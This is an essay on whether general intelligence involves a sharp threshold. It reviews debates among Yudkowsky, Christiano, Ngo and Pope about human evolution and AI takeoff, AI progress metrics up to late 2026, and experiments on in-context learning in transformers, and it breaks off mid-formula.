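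This is a better candidate for a threshold, but the example doesn't isolate it. You can't tell a chimpanzee the rules of a game, so its failure to plan from them might reflect a lack of language. Programmers also ran planning programs on universal computers decades ago, and the resulting systems were not generally intelligent.

Ruthenis grants that animals might have the general method in a weak form, which would be hard to distinguish from a good set of specialised habits. But if chimpanzees may be general but weak, the gap between them and us may be one of degree, so it is no longer evidence that generality is binary.

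### Things people cannot grasp

We could also be missing things without knowing it. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people feel their intelligence is general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Ruthenis answers that blind spots would leave traces. We might see octopuses regularly carry out a series of actions that benefited them and never work out why it succeeded. In practice, biologists can usually work this out. People can't navigate by echoes as bats do, but they have come to understand how it works. For a long time nobody knew how bats avoided obstacles in the dark. Then in 1938 Donald Griffin and George Pierce detected the bats' calls with an instrument that picked up sounds too high for human ears.

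This is reasonable evidence that we have fewer blind spots than a sceptic might fear. It can't rule out blind spots whose effects we never notice, and any of today's unsolved problems might turn out to be a blind spot. It is also only weak evidence for a jump between animal and human minds, because people didn't understand most of nature for most of their history, and came to understand it by pooling observations and building instruments over many generations.

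People also differ a great deal in what they can understand. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the journalist John Horgan objects that most people can't make sense of quantum mechanics, and neither can most physicists, who accept it because it predicts experimental results so accurately. Horgan finds this unsurprising, since natural selection shaped our brains for reproducing and not for understanding black holes. Deutsch thinks quantum mechanics makes perfect sense if every possible outcome happens in some universe, but Horgan replies that very few other physicists are persuaded.

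A defender of universality can say that people differ only in speed, memory and interest, like fast and slow laptops running the same program. Calculus was at the frontier of mathematics in the seventeenth century, and teenagers now learn it at school because teachers have found easier ways to teach it. So a subject that is too hard for nearly everyone need not stay that way. But if defenders attribute every failure to understand to a shortage of time or memory, no human failure could count against the theory, and they could explain a chimpanzee's failures the same way.

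### Universal in principle, slow in practice

A universal system can still be too slow to be useful. It is easy to write a program that will eventually solve any solvable problem whose answers a computer can check. It tries every possible program, starting with the shortest, and runs them in turns so that none holds up the others. If the shortest program that solves the problem is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, there may be 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs to try. Even at a billion programs a second, trying them all would take 80 trillion years, nearly 6,000 times the age of the universe.

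Ruthenis knows about such algorithms, and describes general intelligence partly as the ability to find good methods for a new environment quickly, without much trial and error. That excludes blind search, but "quickly" and "without much" are matters of degree. Turing's universality is all or nothing because it ignores how long a computation takes and how much memory it uses. The strongest objection is that once speed is part of the definition, the analogy with Turing gives no reason to expect a sharp line. There might still be one, as there is in a chain reaction, but finding it would require measuring actual minds.

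### Humans as specialists

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then about to leave Meta, took the opposite view in December 2025. He told a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they lack the speed and memory to search through enough possible moves.

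Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which in principle can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all.

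Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, responded two months later. They doubt that the brain is approximately universal, and argue that even if it is, real people have too little memory, time and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

LeCun had illustrated how small this fraction is in an earlier interview. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of *n* on-off signals has to cover 2ⁿ combinations. It can answer each one either way, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. Three signals allow 256 rules, and ten allow more than 10³⁰⁸. LeCun imagined a visual system with a million signals, which could compute almost none of the possible rules.

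The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every physical object. Storing an arbitrary rule takes one bit for each combination of signals, so a memory of 10¹⁵ bits can store a rule for at most 49 signals. Doubling the memory adds only one more. By this standard, a chimpanzee, a person and the world's largest data centre are all extremely specialised, and the differences between them are tiny.

Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with programs that are not especially difficult to write. This argument is about capability rather than generality, since an agent could lose to those programs and still be perfectly general.

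Moravec's paradox is better evidence for their view. People find walking easy and long multiplication hard, while computers multiply easily but took decades to walk at all well. Our uneven abilities reflect what our ancestors needed. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people are superb at adapting, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. But flying an aeroplane and proving a theorem seem to fall outside that range, unless it is so wide that calling it specialised means very little.

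### No free lunch

The claim that general intelligence is impossible often rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, mentioned earlier in connection with Legg and Hutter's weights. Predicting the third of three coin tosses from the first two shows why the theorem holds. There are eight possible sequences, and each opening pair, such as two heads, continues with heads in one and tails in another, so any prediction after that pair is right once and wrong once. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time. The same holds for longer sequences.

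Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorem against definitions of AI that require success at everything. François Chollet had used it in 2017 to argue that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He pointed out that some sequences are more likely than others in our world, so that after a thousand heads in a row, another head is more likely than a tail.

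Yudkowsky's example is a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

For example, after four heads and no tails, this is 5/6. The table compares the probabilities that the rule and a method that always uses 50% give to a particular sequence of 100 flips.

| Sequence | Always 50% | Laplace's rule |
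|---|---|---|
| 50 heads and 50 tails, in any one order | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 1.0 × 10³¹ |
| 100 heads | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 101 |

Laplace's rule does worse by a factor of eight on the evenly balanced sequence, which is its worst case. With 100 heads it does better by a factor of more than 10²⁸, so the most it can lose is small compared with what it can gain.

Yudkowsky ranks prediction methods by how general they are. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works only for coins with that bias, while Laplace's rule works for a coin with any bias. A person can also notice that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-in-three chance of heads. An ideal method that considers every computable pattern and favours the simple ones, as Legg and Hutter's measure does with environments, is more general still, though nobody could ever run it in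 full.

Chollet had also asked whether a newly made human brain could control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied that the part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed 73% rule and never learn, or it might be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 73% but changes with new flips. If the coin landed heads 7% of the time, the estimate from Laplace's rule would fall to about 13% after a thousand more flips and below 8% after ten thousand. Even if our control of movement is fixed, people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to drive cars.

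Yudkowsky agrees that no mind can solve every problem. Suppose someone chooses a long random string and publishes only a scrambled version that nobody can unscramble. A tiny program that already contains the string could output it, but no superintelligence could work it out. Yet he calls it a fallacy to conclude that the human range is therefore unremarkable. People have walked on the Moon, which no octopus could do, and it doesn't matter that they would be helpless in a universe without regularities.

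This is a good answer to the claim that "general" means nothing when applied to people. It doesn't show that our ancestors crossed a threshold, and it fits awkwardly with the idea that they became universal, because Yudkowsky's ordering puts people partway up. He sometimes describes an AI that would be more general than humans, such as one that could rewrite its own ways of thinking to write programs without bugs. Ruthenis considers this disagreement mostly verbal, and says that people already have the complete general method but can't use it to alter certain parts of their minds. The disagreement still matters to the search for a threshold, because if a mind could be more general than ours, any threshold our ancestors crossed may not be the last.

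## Whether human evolution is a guide to AI development

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems will probably cross thresholds in intelligence, and they argue this partly from human evolution. In the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, they note that human and chimpanzee brains look very similar inside. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and neither has a special module for engineering. The main difference in gross anatomy is size. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, and that was enough to let humans, alone among the apes, reach the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence has at least one threshold, and that if humans crossed one, AI probably can too.

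They don't claim to know where the next threshold is. A model three or four times larger than today's might reach it, or reaching it might take a new design and ten years of research. Size alone is a poor guide, because models have already grown by far more than brains did. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-4, released about four years later, had 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate, which is 1,200 times as many, or more than six triplings.

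Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that the thresholds humans crossed may not recur in AI. Language and science transformed human life, but AI had some knowledge of both from the start because developers train models on text by people who already had them. This removes two of the best candidates for a future threshold, grammar and cumulative culture. The remaining candidates are specific to machines. If AI lacks long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, for example, adding them might suddenly make its other abilities much more useful. AI that can build better AI might also start a chain reaction. Comparing humans with chimpanzees provides little evidence about whether either will happen.

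### What natural selection was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that natural selection had hardly been favouring technology, science or culture. Because a chimpanzee's success depends on other things, simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture could have gone unused for millions of years. Once selection began to favour such changes, progress was fast.

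Suppose a grower breeds apples for sweetness for a century. By the end, sweetness rises slowly because the grower has already made the easy improvements. If the grower then starts selecting for apples that keep through the winter, the apples may keep much longer within a few generations. Someone who measured only how long they kept would see a sudden jump, although nothing unusual had happened to the trees.

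Christiano expects AI development to differ from human evolution because developers select for usefulness throughout. If so, usefulness should rise smoothly, as sweetness did. He adds that human intelligence benefits groups more than individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, and that natural selection acts mainly on individuals. This fits the model in which accurate copying has no net benefit until enough others can do it.

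The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). To test whether human progress would have been much less abrupt if natural selection had favoured culture all along, he considered whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and gave this a 50% chance. He gave only a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems.

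If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. A commenter asked why, in that case, Ngo had moved only slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. Ngo answered that he was rebutting a rebuttal of one piece of support for a larger argument, and that at each level he became less confident that everyone was still discussing the right thing.

He also divided his confidence among three explanations of why other animals lack advanced culture:

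| Main reason animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't very useful without better general and social skills | 40% | A skill could suddenly become valuable once others are good enough |
| Natural selection doesn't directly favour it | 45% | Developers who select for usefulness might avoid a jump |
| It is too complex for them to evolve | 15% | A difficult skill could arrive quickly once its prerequisites exist |

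In favour of the 40% explanation, Ngo noted that skills last much longer when copying becomes slightly more accurate. Culture may also be worth more in larger groups. In favour of the 45% explanation, he noted that language needs both a speaker and a listener, and that the listener has to trust the speaker. But animals have overcome similar problems with other kinds of cooperation, often by starting among relatives. As for complexity, infants learn language impressively easily, which may depend on abilities that chimpanzees would have to evolve first.

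Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo had asked the wrong question about chimpanzees. He wrote that there are of course simple changes that would make them better at culture, since otherwise humans could hardly have evolved. He thought Ngo should have asked whether developers would overlook the equivalent changes in AI. Some readers had even taken a "yes" to Ngo's question as evidence for sudden progress, because Yudkowsky expects simple changes with large effects.

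Shah also objected to describing human evolution as the correction of an oversight. He compared it to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast because of that background. A graph of the student's ability in algebra would show a leap, but only because the student had been trying to learn something else. Ngo replied that culture eventually greatly increased human reproduction, so one could equally say that natural selection had been slow to produce it. Shah questioned whether a monkey with slightly more culture than its neighbours would have more offspring.

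That is the right question, and if the answer is no, Christiano's account of the human jump looks good. To illustrate the disagreement, Ngo suggested imagining that monkeys were bred for thousands of generations, always from those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano and Shah would expect the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than ours was. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump similar to ours.

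### What developers might overlook

Even if natural selection neglected culture, AI developers could neglect something too. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, which most AI researchers dismissed for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of simple ones in 1969. Similarly, someone who had never seen culture might not have predicted that it would help chimpanzees.

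Developers also don't select directly for everything they want. They train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope its abilities extend further. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and its ability to translate or do arithmetic was a by-product. By Christiano's own reasoning, abilities that nobody is selecting for can change abruptly. He can reply that the field still compares models by their usefulness and drops the ones that disappoint, but this happens after training, when an unexpected ability is already there.

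The growth of computing power could make oversights matter more. If new ideas can substitute for extra computing power, steady growth in computing will smooth out progress between discoveries. But some ideas are useful only on large computers. If researchers find such an idea long after large enough computers are available, they can make years' worth of progress at once. Ngo thought AI had probably moved into this second situation, though he was very uncertain.

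However, the research group AI Impacts found that sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology. Shah also found it odd to expect less capable researchers to produce more jumps, since the jump to nuclear weapons required a deep insight into physics. Both points make a jump seem less likely, but neither shows that developers are selecting for the right things.

### The 2021 exchanges

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021, in notes that open a published exchange between the two. He mainly objected to the assumption that a slightly worse system will have a slightly smaller effect. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of what makes a human brain work, he wrote, but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Apes do not drive cars with ten times as many accidents as people, and they have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon.

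He accepted that something gradual always precedes a jump. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their uranium pile was almost ready to sustain one. But it produced no useful power, so anyone watching for useful power would have had little warning.

Yudkowsky's best point is that selection for making handaxes and outwitting other people produced brains that could also learn chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. Natural selection had time to add relatively few genes, so a small change to an apelike brain must be able to make many subjects learnable at once. Christiano's reply may explain why this change came so late, but not why one change had such wide effects.

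Culture offers an explanation, though. If the change mainly let people learn from one another, whole populations developed each new subject over thousands of years, and the brain needed no hidden readiness for metallurgy beyond the ability to learn from a metalworker. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said that he had once found the human example fairly compelling, but that culture seemed to be part of the cause and that AI training would have no comparable shift.

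Yudkowsky replied that machines have advantages humans lacked. Developers can run more copies of an AI or give it more computing power, whereas people can't join their brains together. Ngo pointed out that it was hard at the time to improve a neural network by giving it more computing power after training. That has since changed, because reasoning models can work on a problem for longer before they answer. More generally, Yudkowsky thought that the future of AI looks simple only because it hasn't happened yet, and he advised people to "guess some weird thresholds will also pop up".

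Ngo then gave a reason to expect fewer of them. People can do whatever an AI can't, so a partly capable AI is already useful. No other species helped our ancestors in this way. If one had already had culture, our ancestors could have learned from it and developed more gradually. Animals also have to do everything they need to survive, while an AI that writes good first drafts is useful even if it can't check facts.

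If AI does half of a job instantly and a person does the rest, the person can finish twice as many jobs in the same time. If AI does 90%, the person can finish ten times as many, and at 99%, a hundred times as many. An AI working alone would finish no jobs until it could do 100% of the work. Human help therefore spreads out the gains, but they still rise very steeply near the end because the last few tasks left to the person limit how many jobs get finished.

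The two sides made different predictions about the economy. Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so, at which doubling takes about 23 years. So even Christiano's "slow" version would be far faster than any past growth in world output. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% until an AI was powerful enough to bypass the human economy. Output has not yet doubled at either speed, and if Yudkowsky is right, people could not use ordinary growth figures to see such an AI coming.

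### A single case that includes us

Any inference from human evolution relies on one example. Ngo looked for other big jumps in the history of life and suggested the appearance of many-celled organisms and the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major animal groups appeared. He also considered invasive species and runaway sexual selection, which can produce features like the peacock's tail. He thought these were better described as changes in what selection favoured, which is what Christiano says about humans.

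Human evolution is also an example we were bound to observe. Suppose humans evolved only because fifty helpful mutations happened together by a very unlikely coincidence. On almost every planet with apes, this would never happen, but anyone who wonders about it must live on a planet where it did. Our existence therefore doesn't show that the step from apes to humans was likely, and AI developers might never find anything like it.

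We would find ourselves in a successful species whether it had succeeded by a leap or by many small steps, so our being here gives us no special reason to believe in a leap. Skulls also get larger gradually in the fossil record, which doesn't suggest that fifty mutations occurred at once.

### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes a more fundamental objection. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump came from a peculiarity of evolution that AI training doesn't share. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas.)

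Pope supposes that a brain makes at least two small updates a second. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. He says most animals lose everything their brains learned when they die. If human culture saves even one ten-thousandth of that learning, culture will change about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. In his view, progress sped up suddenly because humans stopped losing what they had learned, and brains could have improved smoothly the whole time.

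Developers have no such waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. They usually start each new model from scratch, but if each model uses ten times as much computation as the one before, reusing all the earlier computation would add only about 11% to the newest model's total (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). If each model used only twice as much, reuse would double the total, which is still far less than a factor of 100,000.

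Pope draws too sharp a contrast between humans and other animals, because other species have traditions too. Pope's explanation therefore implies a threshold, which our ancestors must have crossed when they began to pass on enough knowledge for later generations to build on. But machines learn from the knowledge humans have accumulated, so they start past that threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this point, and Pope agrees.

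The same waste occurs on a smaller scale when people use AI. A model can pick up a task from examples in its input, but its weights don't change, and it loses what it worked out when the conversation ends. Developers recover some of this by training new models on the output of old ones. Steven Byrnes, who reviewed the dispute in 2025, was more interested in AI that could generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them indefinitely, all by itself. He doubted that the reasoning models of the time would lead to this, and expected developers to train such an AI in some other way.

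Pope accepts that AI could still improve very fast, either by coming to contribute more to AI research than people do or by learning to gather the data it needs to improve. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture gave humans, since neither would suddenly make learning thousands of times faster. Each possibility would also need its own evidence from AI research, rather than from human evolution.

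### The record to late 2026

Some of that evidence is now available. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

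The scores then exceeded that trend. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154, with an error range of about 152 to 158. The gain over that year was therefore between 16 and 22 points, ignoring any error in the newer score.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at Anthropic's internal data for the same period. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. That would be a feedback loop of the kind Yudkowsky and Pope both describe. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

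The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts begun in 2024, that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward, usually after pretraining) later than OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and each company sped up once. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants weren't good enough yet.

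Another reader, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and suggests a substantial one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This also fits the points quite well. With so few models to plot, it is hard to tell a jump from a change of speed, and the argument about thresholds depends on that distinction.

The sharpest change is in *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

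That apparent threshold may have a duller explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply the research it had accumulated and use previously unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from that month as two years of research coming to fruition. If this is right, it is a good example of what Ngo had in mind. Progress would have come in a burst because people had been held up, without the model needing a new kind of thinking.

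The burst is also much less visible in what models can do. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a note of 5 December in which METR treats OpenAI's loss as breaking its trend, but not Epoch's index or METR's own similar index. To explain the difference, METR tentatively suggests that models vary in how well they use the chance to write longer answers. A record score a few points above an index's trend line is compatible with the trend being unbroken, since it takes more than one such score to establish a new trend.

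Models with about the same loss can also differ in ability. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, scores at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best scores overall.

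### What a smooth curve can hide

This record fits Christiano's view somewhat better. Developers select for test scores and usefulness, and combined scores have risen fairly steadily, sometimes faster and sometimes slower, but without a jump like the one between apes and people. However, Yudkowsky had always said that some measure would look smooth, and in 2021 he told Ngo that he could recall no particular predictions about what AI would be able to do by then. If one view made the steady scores 90% likely and the other made them 50% likely, the scores should shift the odds between the two views by a factor of only 1.8.

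Yudkowsky suspected that AI without much general intelligence would be worse at science than even a person at the 10th percentile. It might keep up with an economics professor by reusing arguments from the internet, he said, but that would not enable it to do science. In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Either AI had acquired a good deal of general intelligence by then, without an obvious threshold in the scores, or original mathematics requires less of it than he thought.

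How large a change looks also depends on the scale. Loss is an average over *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With natural logarithms, which researchers usually use, a model whose loss falls by 0.022 gives a typical passage of 100 tokens about nine times the probability it did before. If the loss falls by 0.156, the probability is about six million times as high. Both descriptions are correct, but the same change looks modest in loss and enormous in probability. Points on Epoch's index have no natural size either, so a straight line on that scale could be a curve on another.

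A combined score also measures capability better than generality. A model could gain ten points by improving at the mathematics and programming it was already good at, or by becoming able to do many new kinds of work. To find a threshold in generality, researchers would have to plot each new model's success against difficulty for many kinds of problem and look for a generation in which many unrelated gaps closed at once. This may be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

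An accelerating curve alone isn't evidence of such a threshold. AI that speeds up research can make later models arrive sooner, even if each differs from the last only in degree. Nearly every point on these charts is a finished model, so the charts can't show whether a model's abilities developed gradually or abruptly during training.

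## How generality appears when neural networks are trained

Researchers can train a neural network many times, changing only its size, its data or the length of training, and test each version on problems that weren't in its training data. They can also save copies during training to see whether an ability grew slowly or appeared between one copy and the next. Nobody can rerun human evolution this way, with a slightly larger brain or a slightly better ability to imitate others.

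### From Deep Blue to GPT-3

"General" can describe a training method or the system it produces, and the methods became general first. IBM's engineers built much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge in by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and used one method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. MuZero learned the same three games without being given the rules, and learned 57 Atari games as well. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the AlphaZero network that played chess was, like Deep Blue, unable to play Go.

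| System | One method, several domains | One network, several domains | Learns new tasks from its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | No | No | No |
| AlphaGo (2016) | No | No | No |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Yes | No | No |
| MuZero (2019) | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gato (2022) | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

DeepMind's Gato was a single network trained to do about 600 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It generally needed more training to take up a new task. GPT-3 worked only with text, but it could often pick up a task from a few examples in its input. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends judging generality by how much a system learns, not how much it knows. By that standard, GPT-3 was more general than Gato.

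*In-context learning* is learning from examples in the input, without any change to the network's weights. Suppose a user tells a model that 3 gives 7 and 5 gives 11, then asks what 10 gives. A model that answers 21 has found the rule "double it and add one", but it may only have recognised a rule that appeared thousands of times in its training data. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a similar contrast between two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth learns the map. Both do fine on Alice's usual routes, and the difference shows only when they have to drive somewhere new.

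### Recognising old tasks and learning new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, built a test that separates the Alices from the Beths. They used transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplies eight input numbers by eight fixed weights and adds up the results. The network received up to 16 examples of inputs with slightly noisy answers and had to predict the next answer. The researchers trained networks on between a handful and about a million rules, then tested them on rules that were not in their training data.

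A version with one weight shows the two possible strategies. Suppose that the training tasks only ever used weights of 1 and 2, and that the new task has a weight of 3, so an input of 1 gives an answer of 3. A network that recognises old tasks asks which of them fits best. It settles on 2, and more examples won't help. A network that learns the new task estimates the weight from the examples themselves. If weights follow a standard bell curve and the noise has a variance of 0.25, as in the experiment, the best estimate from inputs *x* and answers *y* is

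Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + 0.25)

One example gives 3/1.25 = 2.4, and sixteen identical ones give 48/16.25 = 2.95. The 0.25 keeps the estimate cautious while examples are few.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks performed like ideal recognisers, excellent on old tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, they gradually moved to the second strategy. To look for a threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave the networks more examples of each training task. They found one between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, the extra practice made a network more of a recogniser, while above it the same practice made the network better at learning new tasks.

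An ideal recogniser with the same collection of known tasks did much worse on new tasks than the networks did, so the networks' success can't be explained just by matching each new task to a similar old one. The networks had learned a method that was somewhat less accurate on the training tasks but also worked on new ones.

In Adler's terms, this is a superficial difference in kind. Recognising and learning are different procedures, but which one the network uses depends on the number of training tasks, which is a difference in degree. Performance still changed smoothly as the number of tasks grew. Raventós and colleagues infer that the change would be perfectly sharp only if the network had unlimited practice on each task.

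### What moves the threshold

Doubling the number of inputs from 8 to 16, and again to 32, roughly doubled the threshold each time, whereas covering the space of possible rules with known examples would have taken exponentially more tasks. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but made the networks less accurate. Among small networks, larger ones had a higher threshold, presumably because they can memorise more tasks before they need another method. If size alone produced generality, one would expect larger networks to have a lower threshold.

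The range of the tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each task as a direction in space and trains networks only on directions within a certain angle of a starting one. Networks trained on too few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow range could learn new tasks within that range but not outside it. When the range reached about 120 degrees, they could also learn tasks pointing almost the opposite way. This second transition occurred at about the same range when the researchers changed the number of dimensions or the depth of the network. Mixing different types of task can also speed up learning, according to *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), which notes that researchers use "task diversity" for both the number of tasks and the number of types.

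Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found similar transitions with pictures. They made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by mixing up the pixels and shuffling which label went with which digit. With few tasks, the network memorised them and gained nothing from examples. With more, it used the examples to work out which of its training tasks it was facing. It learned new tasks only when trained on at least 8,192. After seeing 99 examples, a network trained only on digits labelled 62% of clothing pictures correctly, compared with 51% for ordinary training on the same examples and 10% for guessing. Its generality was limited, however, and it got only 19% right on small colour photographs.

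The best predictor of success was how much information a network could hold about the examples it had just received. The number of parameters mattered less. This finding resembles Cantlon and Piantadosi's proposal that human intelligence came from a greater capacity to process information, although the networks also needed enough tasks to practise on.

Kirsch and colleagues also saw a sudden jump during training. The loss often stalled for about 35,000 steps and then dropped abruptly. But when they used the same shuffling of the labels for some of the training examples, which gave the network an easy task to start with, the stall disappeared and the network moved smoothly from memorising to learning. That should make us cautious about treating an abrupt change as a fixed property of the ability.

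GPT-3 came to learn from examples in its context even though nobody had arranged its training text into thousands of small tasks. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for an explanation in the statistics of language. They showed networks eight labelled characters from the world's alphabets, followed by one to identify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could have succeeded by memorising the labels.

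In-context learning appeared anyway if characters came in bursts, with the same one turning up several times in a sequence, and if there were many characters, each of them rare. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800, strengthened the ability. Text has both properties. A news story may repeat an unusual name five times, and most words in the dictionary hardly ever appear.

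Usually, networks that learned well from their input memorised badly, and vice versa. They did both well when the second most common character appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, which is roughly how words are distributed in English. Such data may have a drawback, however. Azizian and Hasan (2025) found in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that training data with many rare cases helps a model choose the right task when conditions change, but makes it generalise worse, especially from little data.

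Chan and colleagues could not get in-context learning from recurrent networks, an older design that passes a fixed-size summary from one step to the next. These networks had as many parameters as the transformers. Kirsch and colleagues found that different designs did about equally well if they had the same amount of memory for the input, so the recurrent networks may have failed because they had too little memory.

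### A race between two methods

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used a small network to explain why networks find the general method at all when memorising gives better results on their training tasks. They trained it on sequences of ten symbols in which the probability of each next symbol depends only on the current one. Each task had a different table of probabilities. To predict what follows a B, a network can identify the table and recall what usually follows B, or it can look back at what followed earlier Bs in the same sequence.

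The second method needs two parts. One attaches to each symbol a record of the symbol before it, and the other searches those records for the current symbol. Neither is much use alone, so the benefit is roughly proportional to their strengths multiplied together. If each part has reached 10% of full strength, the network gets 1% of the benefit, and at 50% it gets 25%. Gibson and colleagues found that the loss fell suddenly even though both parts had grown steadily from early in training, helped by slight regularities in the data.

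This general method took about the same time to form regardless of the number of tables, while memorising took longer with more tables. Whichever method developed faster then inhibited the other. Networks memorised when there were fewer than about 94 tables and used the general method when there were more. Close to this threshold, the outcome depended on chance. In 64 runs that differed only in their random starting weights, some networks found the general method early and others never did.

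Gibson and colleagues tested this account by changing the relative speeds of the general method and memorising. Slowing the general method roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorising by telling the network which table it was facing raised the threshold about tenfold.

A second threshold was at roughly 7,000 tables. Networks trained on between 94 and 7,000 tables learned the general method first and later switched to memorising. Those trained on more stayed general, apparently because they couldn't store all the tables. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how much longer the general stage lasted as tables were added.

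Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In their model, memorising wins when

*γN*^(1 − *α*) Δ*L* > Δ*K*

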